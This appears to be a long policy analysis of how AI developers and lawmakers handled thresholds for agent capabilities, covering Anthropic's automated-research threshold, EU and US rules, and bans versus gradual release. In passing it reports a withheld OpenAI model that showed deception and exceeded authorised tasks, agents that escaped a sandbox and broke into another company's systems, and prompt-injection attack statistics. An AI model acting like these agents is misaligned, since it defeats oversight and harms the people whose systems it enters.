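The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest test of what happens when a company reaches a threshold in its own written policy. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a developer's models meet it if they could replace all of the developer's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate and for automation to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

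Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of about 9² = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate, because progress can also depend on computing power and other inputs.

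Anthropic had made the threshold harder to meet that July. The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. The July version added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had observed under those conditions. It also required further acceleration to seem "likely", whereas the April version required only that it be possible. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that AI help that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere should not count.

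Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

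In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

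METR also examined Anthropic's progress more broadly over 11 weeks, using internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. It published the results on November 5. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

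A threshold of exactly twofold acceleration is hard to apply when the plausible range runs from almost none to nearly threefold. It is even harder for outsiders to apply because they can't see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

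On November 10, Anthropic reported in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on what it observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a particular model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

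The words "or expect" were useful here because benchmarks measure models after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for proof of acceleration would decide too late. Anthropic had already admitted in its filings that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

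Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The July revision gives that prediction some support. But in November Anthropic declared the revised threshold met, even though it could have cited the uncertainty and waited.

### What followed from meeting it

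Meeting the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy commits the company to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic then has to match them. Both situations are hard to establish when competitors keep their work secret.

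The threshold did bring a list of planned work into play:

- ambitious research on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers;
- logs of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and of the methods used to audit it;
- internal attacks on Anthropic's safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside participants in its reward programme;
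- published reports on progress, with outside review.

The work on internal attacks was further along than the policy required. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal of this kind, for its biological weapons safeguards, on October 6, almost three months early. The checks on internal development matter most for this threshold because the danger arises while Anthropic uses AI to do research, whether or not it releases a product.

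The rule on outside review may also have a gap. The April text requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of an expectation and did not say that any existing model had crossed it, so the requirement may apply only to a later model. METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report, so the gap matters less in practice for now.

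Anthropic came closer to a refusal twenty days after the filing. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy did not clearly require this, although it says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing even outside the two situations the policy lists.

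The pause applies to new models and does not change the permissions of existing agents. Halting general release also does not by itself stop Anthropic from using unreleased models in its own research, where the acceleration happens.

### Two refusals, both about models

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it the day before launching Dots. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception than OpenAI would accept and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

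That second problem is in a sense about affordances, because a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous when it has more tools. OpenAI could in principle have released the model as a chatbot with no tools, or required approval for every action, but it withheld the model altogether. This was safer, since outside developers could have built their own scaffolds for it, and a tendency to deceive is a problem in a chatbot too. But the decision did not establish which permissions a better-behaved model should have.

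Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a US executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

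Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice. The system meets the conditions on authority and consequences far better than any company policy, because Anthropic could not overrule the government. It does worse on advance notice and public reasons. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

Withdrawing a model also removes every agent that depends on it, so it can stop a dangerous use of an affordance. But someone using the model to correct grammar loses it along with someone using it to run a company's servers, and a different model can start running those servers with the same passwords the next day.

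### Would a law notice a new affordance?

Company policies shaped the laws that followed them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. As one would expect, the laws, like the policies, focus on models and catastrophic risk.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers affordances most fully. The affordances in its safety chapter include human oversight and access to tools, computing power and physical systems. The code treats them as sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Published in July 2025, the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

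After release, the code also requires a developer to update its safety report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code lists access to additional tools as an example. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to complete the new assessment before offering the changed version. For a sufficiently important tool, this could amount to a go or no-go decision with regulatory oversight.

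Whether a step triggers a new assessment depends largely on whether the developer considers the change material. The code requires developers to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An unrestricted network connection for a model that is good at hacking should clearly prompt a new assessment, while a saved payment card for buying shoes probably would not. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the EU's AI Office can question them.

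California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also publish information when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Connecting an unchanged model to people's accounts would probably not count as modifying it.

Unlike company policies, SB 53 carries a fine of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own published framework. A company that wrote "we will not let our agents spend money until they pass this test" into its framework could be fined for breaking that promise. But the company decides what goes into the framework, and it has a reason to leave out promises it might regret. According to Anthropic's scaling policy, the company handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so a commitment in the scaling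 policy is not automatically enforceable under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might notice that an agent has gained new powers since the last audit, but could not object beforehand.

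Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. None had become law by December 4.

| Rule | What it attaches to | Would it cover a new affordance for a released model? |
|---|---|---|
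| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, including material changes in tools or use | Yes, if the developer judges that the change matters to one of the listed risks |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified models, published frameworks and serious incidents | Probably only if the developer's framework mentions it or an incident follows |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and serious incidents | Much the same as SB 53 |
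| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator treats the new access as making the model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not through the approval itself, which comes before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies and liability for models' unintended actions | Yes, through liability, but only after the agent has harmed someone |

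Unlike the other rules, the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act does not depend on identifying the right threshold. A developer would be responsible for an agent's unintended action against a third party whether the agent had used a browser, a stored password or a wallet. This would give the developer a reason to consider each new kind of access before granting it. However, a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a catastrophe. The draft also covers harm to third parties, so it might not help a user whose own agent empties their account.

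In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's pause, Amodei (2026) also proposed a different kind of rule, under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would restrict what a company may use a model for, even if the model had passed its tests. The rule would apply to AI research. Neither it nor the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act would make a company stop before giving an existing agent a login or a payment card.

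## Why was almost no step treated as a go or no-go decision?

No developer has explained why it made no formal go or no-go decision, so any account of the reasons involves some inference. Developers have said a lot about how they made new affordances safer, but they have rarely said whether they considered withholding them. The evidence consists of launch announcements, court testimony, press reports about internal debates, and the order of events. It can show that a particular pressure existed, but rarely that this pressure was the deciding factor in a particular step.

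### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

Developers may have made go or no-go decisions in private. Companies do not usually publish minutes of their product launch meetings. Some former OpenAI employees had also signed agreements not to disparage the company, so their silence is weak evidence that no such decisions were made.

OpenAI has people whose job is to review launches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, would chair that committee and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would no longer be on it.

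An earlier body, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release. Several witnesses discussed it in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

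OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, gave more serious evidence. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer may have been referring to this episode in claiming that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, as the Piedmont Exedra reported. That is only the lawyer's contention, and Musk owns a competing AI company.

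The testimony supports the view that OpenAI held real reviews, because staff objected when someone seemed to avoid one. It also shows a weakness, since a board that executives can bypass cannot reliably refuse anything. The witnesses were talking about models, and none of them described a review of a browser, a login or a payment card.

Better evidence of a decision about an affordance comes from the months before Operator. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had delayed its agents because of prompt injection. An OpenAI employee explained that an agent controlling a computer is exposed to more attacks than a chatbot and can do more damage when one succeeds. Some OpenAI staff were reportedly surprised that Anthropic had released computer use and only advised developers to isolate the model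 from sensitive data. People at OpenAI had therefore considered a specific risk and, for a time, chosen not to launch.

OpenAI then released Operator in January 2025 without solving the problem. That December, Nolan (2025) reported that the company expected some attacks on AI browsers to continue indefinitely. At some point it must have concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Neither Landymore nor Nolan reports how much risk that was or who accepted it.

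A review can also stop a release. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

The premise that nobody decided anything is therefore probably too strong for OpenAI's own launches. But private reviews cannot have covered all seven thresholds. AutoGPT's developer needed no company's permission to release it, and there was no launch to review when Claude Code users began letting the agent work on its own for longer.

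### Steps too small to stand out

If each change is only slightly larger than the last, people may never reach a point that obviously calls for a decision. Run length is a good example. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from 25 minutes to 45 without any new permission, and no length in between stood out as a threshold. The same applies to approvals in coding tools, which Cursor compared to a dial, and to some extent to the path from saving notes to editing a scaffold.

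It describes other steps badly. Whether a browser can submit forms, a sandbox can reach the network, or a remote browser accepts passwords is a yes-or-no question. OpenAI set these three limits itself, so it knew where they were.

Developers also combine small steps into large ones. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the product's team, describes how ChatGPT agent combined two kinds of browsing, a terminal and connections to other services on one virtual computer. The team emphasised what the agent could do with these tools together. The launch was also an obvious time to ask what could go wrong when one agent had them all.

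Gradual changes can add up to a large risk even when someone reviews every step. Suppose a company refuses any change that adds more than a 1% chance of a serious accident. It considers ten changes, each of which adds 0.5%, and approves them all. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, nearly five times the limit. A reviewer who applied the limit to the running total would have refused the third change, which raises the risk from just under 1% to about 1.5%.

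Real risks are seldom independent. If one flaw would cause all ten accidents, the total could be as low as 0.5%. It could also exceed 4.9%, because some abilities are much more dangerous together. In the planted-email attack, the agent has to read a stranger's message, find a private document and send it to someone. An agent with only one of these abilities could not complete the theft, so a reviewer who considered each one alone could approve all three.

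A reviewer who sees only the success rate for a single attempt can badly underestimate a persistent attacker, as Anthropic's own tests show. VentureBeat reported results from a system card that the company published in February 2026. In one setting without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached about 98% within 20, so their outcomes were strongly correlated.

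### Someone else had already done it

A developer may see little point in refusing a step that others have already taken. OpenAI gave a version of this reason for plugins in 2023, noting that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. In an online discussion of OpenAI's strategy, a former employee described a common view that hardware and outside research largely determined when risky AI would arrive. People who hold this view would expect one company's restraint to achieve little.

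The order of events often fits the explanation that developers went ahead because others already had. Facebook's researchers connected a language model to a search engine before OpenAI did, people gave OpenClaw access to their accounts before OpenAI launched Dots, and x402 wallets came before purchases in ChatGPT. But plugins are the only step for which there is a public statement that others' work was a reason to proceed.

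Operator is the best evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI waited even after Microsoft and Anthropic had both released agents. A rival's launch may have increased the disadvantage of waiting, but it did not make waiting impossible. The explanation also doesn't apply to whichever company goes first.

A feature in ChatGPT exposes far more people to a flaw than AutoGPT did, because AutoGPT's users had to install it and supply access to a paid API. It also gives attackers a much better reason to look for the flaw. People who argue that the harm is already done overlook this difference between releases.

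### From whether to how

Engineers who find a danger naturally try to fix it, and the discussion can then move from whether to launch to which protections to include. This happened with plugins, when OpenAI used its red teams' findings to design safeguards for a limited release.

It happened again with Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, which OpenAI launched in October 2025. To strengthen it against prompt injection, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker. The attacker searches for planted text that could make the agent send an email or carry out a bank transaction. OpenAI was still doing this useful work after customers had started using the browser.

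OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI uses sandboxes during research, runs alignment tests and monitors models closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at public release. Giving a released model a login or payment card is not a separate stage.

This explanation fits more cases than most of the others do. Developers relied on request limits for browsers, sandboxes for code, automated reviewers for actions, and budgets for payments. Researchers who built self-modifying agents also used sandboxes. Long runs are the exception, because developers added no comparable protection for them and people just gave agents bigger jobs.

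Asking how to launch can be reasonable, because launching is the right decision if a safeguard reduces the risk far enough. But someone still has to decide how far is enough. In Anthropic's February tests, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. That improvement doesn't establish whether an agent that fails this often under sustained attack should have access to someone's inbox.

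### Access approved for a weaker model

The developers of WebGPT, computer use and the Self-Taught Optimizer all went ahead partly because their models were weak and the stakes still low, and this reasoning is documented. It is unclear whether anyone reconsidered the access these models had been given when stronger models arrived.

In a second example, again with invented numbers, risk equals capability multiplied by affordance, and the company accepts a risk of up to 2. The company approves a browser with an affordance score of 1 for a model with capability 1, since the risk is 1. Later it replaces the model with one at capability 10 and keeps the same browser, which raises the risk to 10, five times the limit. To get back to 2, the company would have to cut the affordance score to 0.2, perhaps by limiting the browser to a few trusted sites.

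Developers present this kind of inheritance as a benefit. OpenAI advertises its Agents API, a service for building agents, partly by telling customers they will get better performance from "every upgrade". A customer who accepts an upgrade has no obvious reason to review the files and plugins the agent can already use.

Companies can also reuse an explanation written for one product when they launch another. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison complained that the launch announcement for Atlas relied mostly on a July document about ChatGPT agent to explain prompt injection. OpenAI's security chief posted a more detailed account of the problem soon afterwards.

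The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a better model may make fewer mistakes with the same access. In Trajectory Labs' coding tests, almost no planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, even without permission checks. Greater capability can therefore reduce the risk from strangers' instructions while increasing the damage a model could do if it went beyond its own instructions.

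Developers also test new models before release, so they have regular opportunities to reconsider. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must now revise a model's safety report when new integrations increase risk, and consider at least every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports. The explanation is weakest for payments. Companies designed cards and wallets for agents that could already shop, and the spending limits apply whichever model makes the purchase.

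### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how organisations become used to danger. She was studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025), NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints.

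In Vaughan's account, the officials did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The seals had suffered damage that their design did not allow for. Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers had another reason to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and they recorded that judgment through NASA's normal procedures. NASA made a formal go or no-go decision before every flight, but this did not prevent the accident.

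Part of NASA's mistake was inferring too much from past success. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights before it would still have been about 29%. So the safety record was compatible with a risk that nobody would have knowingly accepted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed with Vaughan's emphasis on culture. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. Perrow argued that this was an exercise of power over people who saw the danger clearly, and that an account of gradual acceptance makes the managers' choice look too innocent. The two readings suggest different remedies. An outsider with fresh eyes could help people who have stopped noticing a risk, but people who see the risk and are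 overruled need the authority to stop the launch.

Writers on software took up Vaughan's idea well before agents existed. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, collected anecdotes about companies that came to tolerate poor practices. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that later applied the concept to AI. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable model outputs trigger consequential actions, see that this usually goes well, and gradually drop human oversight. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

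Vaughan's concept fits some of the history. OpenAI, for example, lifted the ban on logins in its remote browser within months and published no test results to justify the change. But the concept requires a standard from which people depart, and nobody had set one for how long an agent could run or how much it could spend. It also doesn't describe an engineer who loosens a restriction after careful tests, because that engineer is learning from experience rather than getting used to risk.

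A good record is much better evidence for agents than for shuttles that ordinary mistakes are rare, because developers can observe millions of agent sessions. It is weaker evidence about attackers, who may wait until agents have access to something worth stealing.

### Users moved first

In some cases people had already taken a step that a developer might have wanted to decide on. One reason Anthropic gave for making auto mode the default was that many Claude Code users had already switched off some or all permission checks. Mercury's customers were giving virtual cards to agents before the company sold cards for that purpose, and bank customers gave agents their passwords without asking their banks.

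Industry guidance makes it harder to tell who should make the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, the services that agents contact, and users. This fairly describes how agents work, but it also means that each party can reasonably assume another has checked whether a particular combination of tools is safe.

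However, users could only change the settings that developers gave them. AutoGPT users could choose continuous mode only because developers had built it. When Anthropic changed the default, it also changed the mode for people who had never chosen one, so some users' preferences affected the rest. Defaults also do not always follow what users do. For example, OpenAI let Codex users turn on internet access in 2025 but kept it off by default.

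This explanation does not work for WebGPT or the early self-modifying scaffolds, which had no customers. It also explains little about ChatGPT's first browser, which OpenAI itself designed and restricted.

### Commercial pressure

An agent that can do more is easier to sell, and there is good evidence that this commercial incentive affected how people worked at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell testified that the company was "very research-focused" when she joined and became more like a product company over time, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The former employee who described the company's strategy online thought that one of its significant motives was to reap the short-term benefits of AI.

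Schedules also affected safety testing. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI completed its evaluations for a new product in one week. A member of the team responsible said this was enough time to finish the tests, but the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had initially held back some features for further safety work.

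Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Campbell agreed under cross-examination that the goal probably required a lot of funding. If they are right, a company that refused every profitable affordance might not be able to pay for safety research. This supports earning money in general, but it does not show that any particular affordance was safe enough.

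The testimony and reports concern the company's priorities and its tests of models. None of them shows that expected revenue settled a decision about logins, payments or approval prompts. The claim that it did is an inference, though a reasonable one when a company plans to take a share of its agents' transactions, as Meta does with Muse.

Commercial interests can also favour caution. Landymore notes that an agent that emptied a customer's credit card would be a disaster for OpenAI's public image as well as for the customer. The company did delay its product. Commercial interests are a weak explanation for AutoGPT, which one developer released as open-source software, and for the university research on self-modifying agents.

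### Nobody could refuse for everyone

No person or body could decide for the whole field whether agents should have accounts, money or permission to work overnight. OpenAI could keep its own agents off the internet, but not Anthropic's or a hobbyist's. Existing institutions had narrower jobs. An ethics board could review research on human subjects but not a program that rewrote itself, and the Ninth Circuit considered only one company's agent on one website.

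In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and to start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This might prevent a race just before such a system is built, but it does not help a company that wants its rivals to wait before connecting agents to bank accounts.

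The argument about rivals is more persuasive when companies have no common authority over them, because a company that refuses alone loses customers without protecting the public from similar products. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, told the court that it was "very suboptimal" if decisions affecting the public came down to one chief executive, and argued for stronger government regulation.

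But this explains only why there was no single decision for everyone. A company can decide about its own product, record the reasons and state in advance what would make it refuse, all without authority over its competitors. Payments are also a partial exception, because card networks and banks could refuse agents across much of the payment system. They chose to set conditions instead, although x402 gave developers a way around them.

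### How well the explanations fit

In some cases, people may have made no choice because they did not know what access a model had. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic searched 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents, then in August 2026 found another set from tests that "also turned out to have internet access". That set included a fourth incident, from January. A launch review cannot cover access that nobody has noticed, so a company also needs to check what its agents can reach.

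The shift from asking whether to take a step to asking how to take it has the broadest direct support, with evidence for six of the seven thresholds. The lack of a common authority applies to almost every threshold but explains less, because each company could still have made its own decision. In the table, "documented" means that statements or records show that the factor played a part, though not that it was the main cause. "Inferred" means that events fit the explanation, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced anyone. "Weak" means that there is little evidence for the factor, or that the facts count against it.

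| Candidate threshold | Small steps | Others did it first | Safeguards changed the question | Approved for a weaker model | Users' choices | Commercial pressure | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Weak | Documented | Documented | Documented | Weak | Inferred | Inferred |
| Code execution | Weak | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
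| Unsupervised multi-step action | Documented | Inferred | Documented | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| Acting in people's accounts | Weak | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| Spending money | Weak | Inferred | Documented | Weak | Documented | Inferred | Weak |
| Long unattended runs | Documented | Inferred | Weak | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
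| Self-modifying scaffolds | Inferred | Weak | Documented | Documented | Weak | Weak | Documented |

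## Would fixed lines have worked better than gradual release?

A fixed line can be a ban, such as a rule that no agent may write and run its own code without limits, or a gate, which stays shut until a developer passes a test. Gradual release, or iterative deployment, means releasing systems in small steps and using the experience from each to guide the next. A developer can combine the two approaches by releasing a system in stages with a gate between them.

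### A ban on unrestricted code

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argued for a ban. They worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They sorted AI systems into five levels and illustrated each with a line or two of program code:

| Level | What the model controls | What the code does |
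|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Prints the model's output |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Follows one of two paths |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Runs the chosen function |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues | Repeats until the model stops it |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | Writes new code and runs it |

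At the first four levels, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting strangers, for example. At the fifth, the agent can write code nobody anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys and marketing, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values such as efficiency, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks grow as users cede control, and found no clear benefit in ceding all of it. They also cited a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

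Mitchell and colleagues argue from how agents could cause harm, but they did not measure how often agents at each level do. What their ban covers also depends heavily on how one reads their definition of "fully autonomous". According to the table, any program that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include ChatGPT's code interpreter from March 2023. In the text, however, the code has to go "beyond predefined constraints", so a program in a firewalled sandbox would be allowed.

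The second reading is more practical, but it makes the ban depend on the sandbox holding. When OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in 2026, they went from permitted to forbidden without anyone deciding that they should. A ban worded this way would need a test of how well the constraints hold, and developers would have to repeat the test for every stronger model.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) instead defined a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that writes unlimited code to do a job its user chose could therefore be fully autonomous under the earlier definition but not under this one. Adewumi and colleagues also rejected any time limit on their proposed ban, because they thought some of their arguments would always apply.

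Companies were already observing one informal line. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, for fear that an agent might drain a bank account. That May, Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets agents make payments. No agreement required companies to hold back purchasing agents, and they faced no penalty for releasing them.

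### Red lines on self-improvement and replication

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on a short list of red lines and presented it to senior Chinese officials the next day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement makes developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

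The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, with more than 300 prominent supporters. It urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 but did not list any prohibitions. Its French edition, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, comes with answers to common questions that give examples of prohibitions without endorsing them, including a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

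It is hard to say whether either clause would have stopped the experiments with self-modifying scaffolds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, researchers started the run, built the sandbox and monitored the changes, which could count as human approval. If people must approve each improvement separately, the experiment broke the rule, and so might an agent that updates its own instructions overnight. The Beijing clause also requires human "assistance". The 2025 example does not, and it applies only to significant improvement but does not define how much is significant.

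The lists barely cover the other six thresholds. The Beijing statement forbids AI systems from unduly increasing their own power and from carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, but it does not restrict browsers, logins or payment cards. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that participants raised at a later meeting. Of these, autonomous control of critical infrastructure is the closest to an affordance.

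Supporters have good reason to keep the list short, since they want rival governments to agree to it and a ban on AI-assisted catastrophe is easier to agree on than a rule about shopping. Even so, participants in the later meeting did not fully agree on specific lines. The campaign's own account of its progress describes six workshops in five countries and expressions of support from political leaders, but no treaty.

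Another weakness of red lines on behaviour is that an agent can cross one before anyone notices. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave breaking into computer systems as an example of something AI must not do, and OpenAI's agents did it in July 2026. Lines on affordances, such as a login or a network connection, are easier to enforce because a person usually has to grant access, and someone could check before that happens. However, most uses of a login are harmless.

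### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, contrasts two views of AI progress. In the first, AI changes suddenly from a toy into something that transforms the world. Developers cannot learn much from today's systems, so they should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld the language model GPT-2. In the second view, progress is continuous and each system resembles the next, so the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, while society has time to adapt.

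The second view implies that delaying affordances can be dangerous. Suppose developers had denied every model access to browsers and accounts until 2026. The first models to get access would have been capable enough to break into companies, and nobody would have had years of experience with prompt injection or careless approvals. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released computer use early.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, and that it rewrote the company's history (Fortune, 2025). GPT-2 is an odd example of a release that wasn't gradual, because OpenAI cautiously published it in four increasingly large versions over nine months in 2019.

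An example with invented numbers helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a fault does 1 unit of damage with a weak model, 10 with a better one and 100 with a strong one. Under gradual release, all three models get the affordance, and developers have a probability *f* of permanently fixing the fault after each of the first two. The expected damage is:

*1 + 10(1 − f) + 100(1 − f)²*

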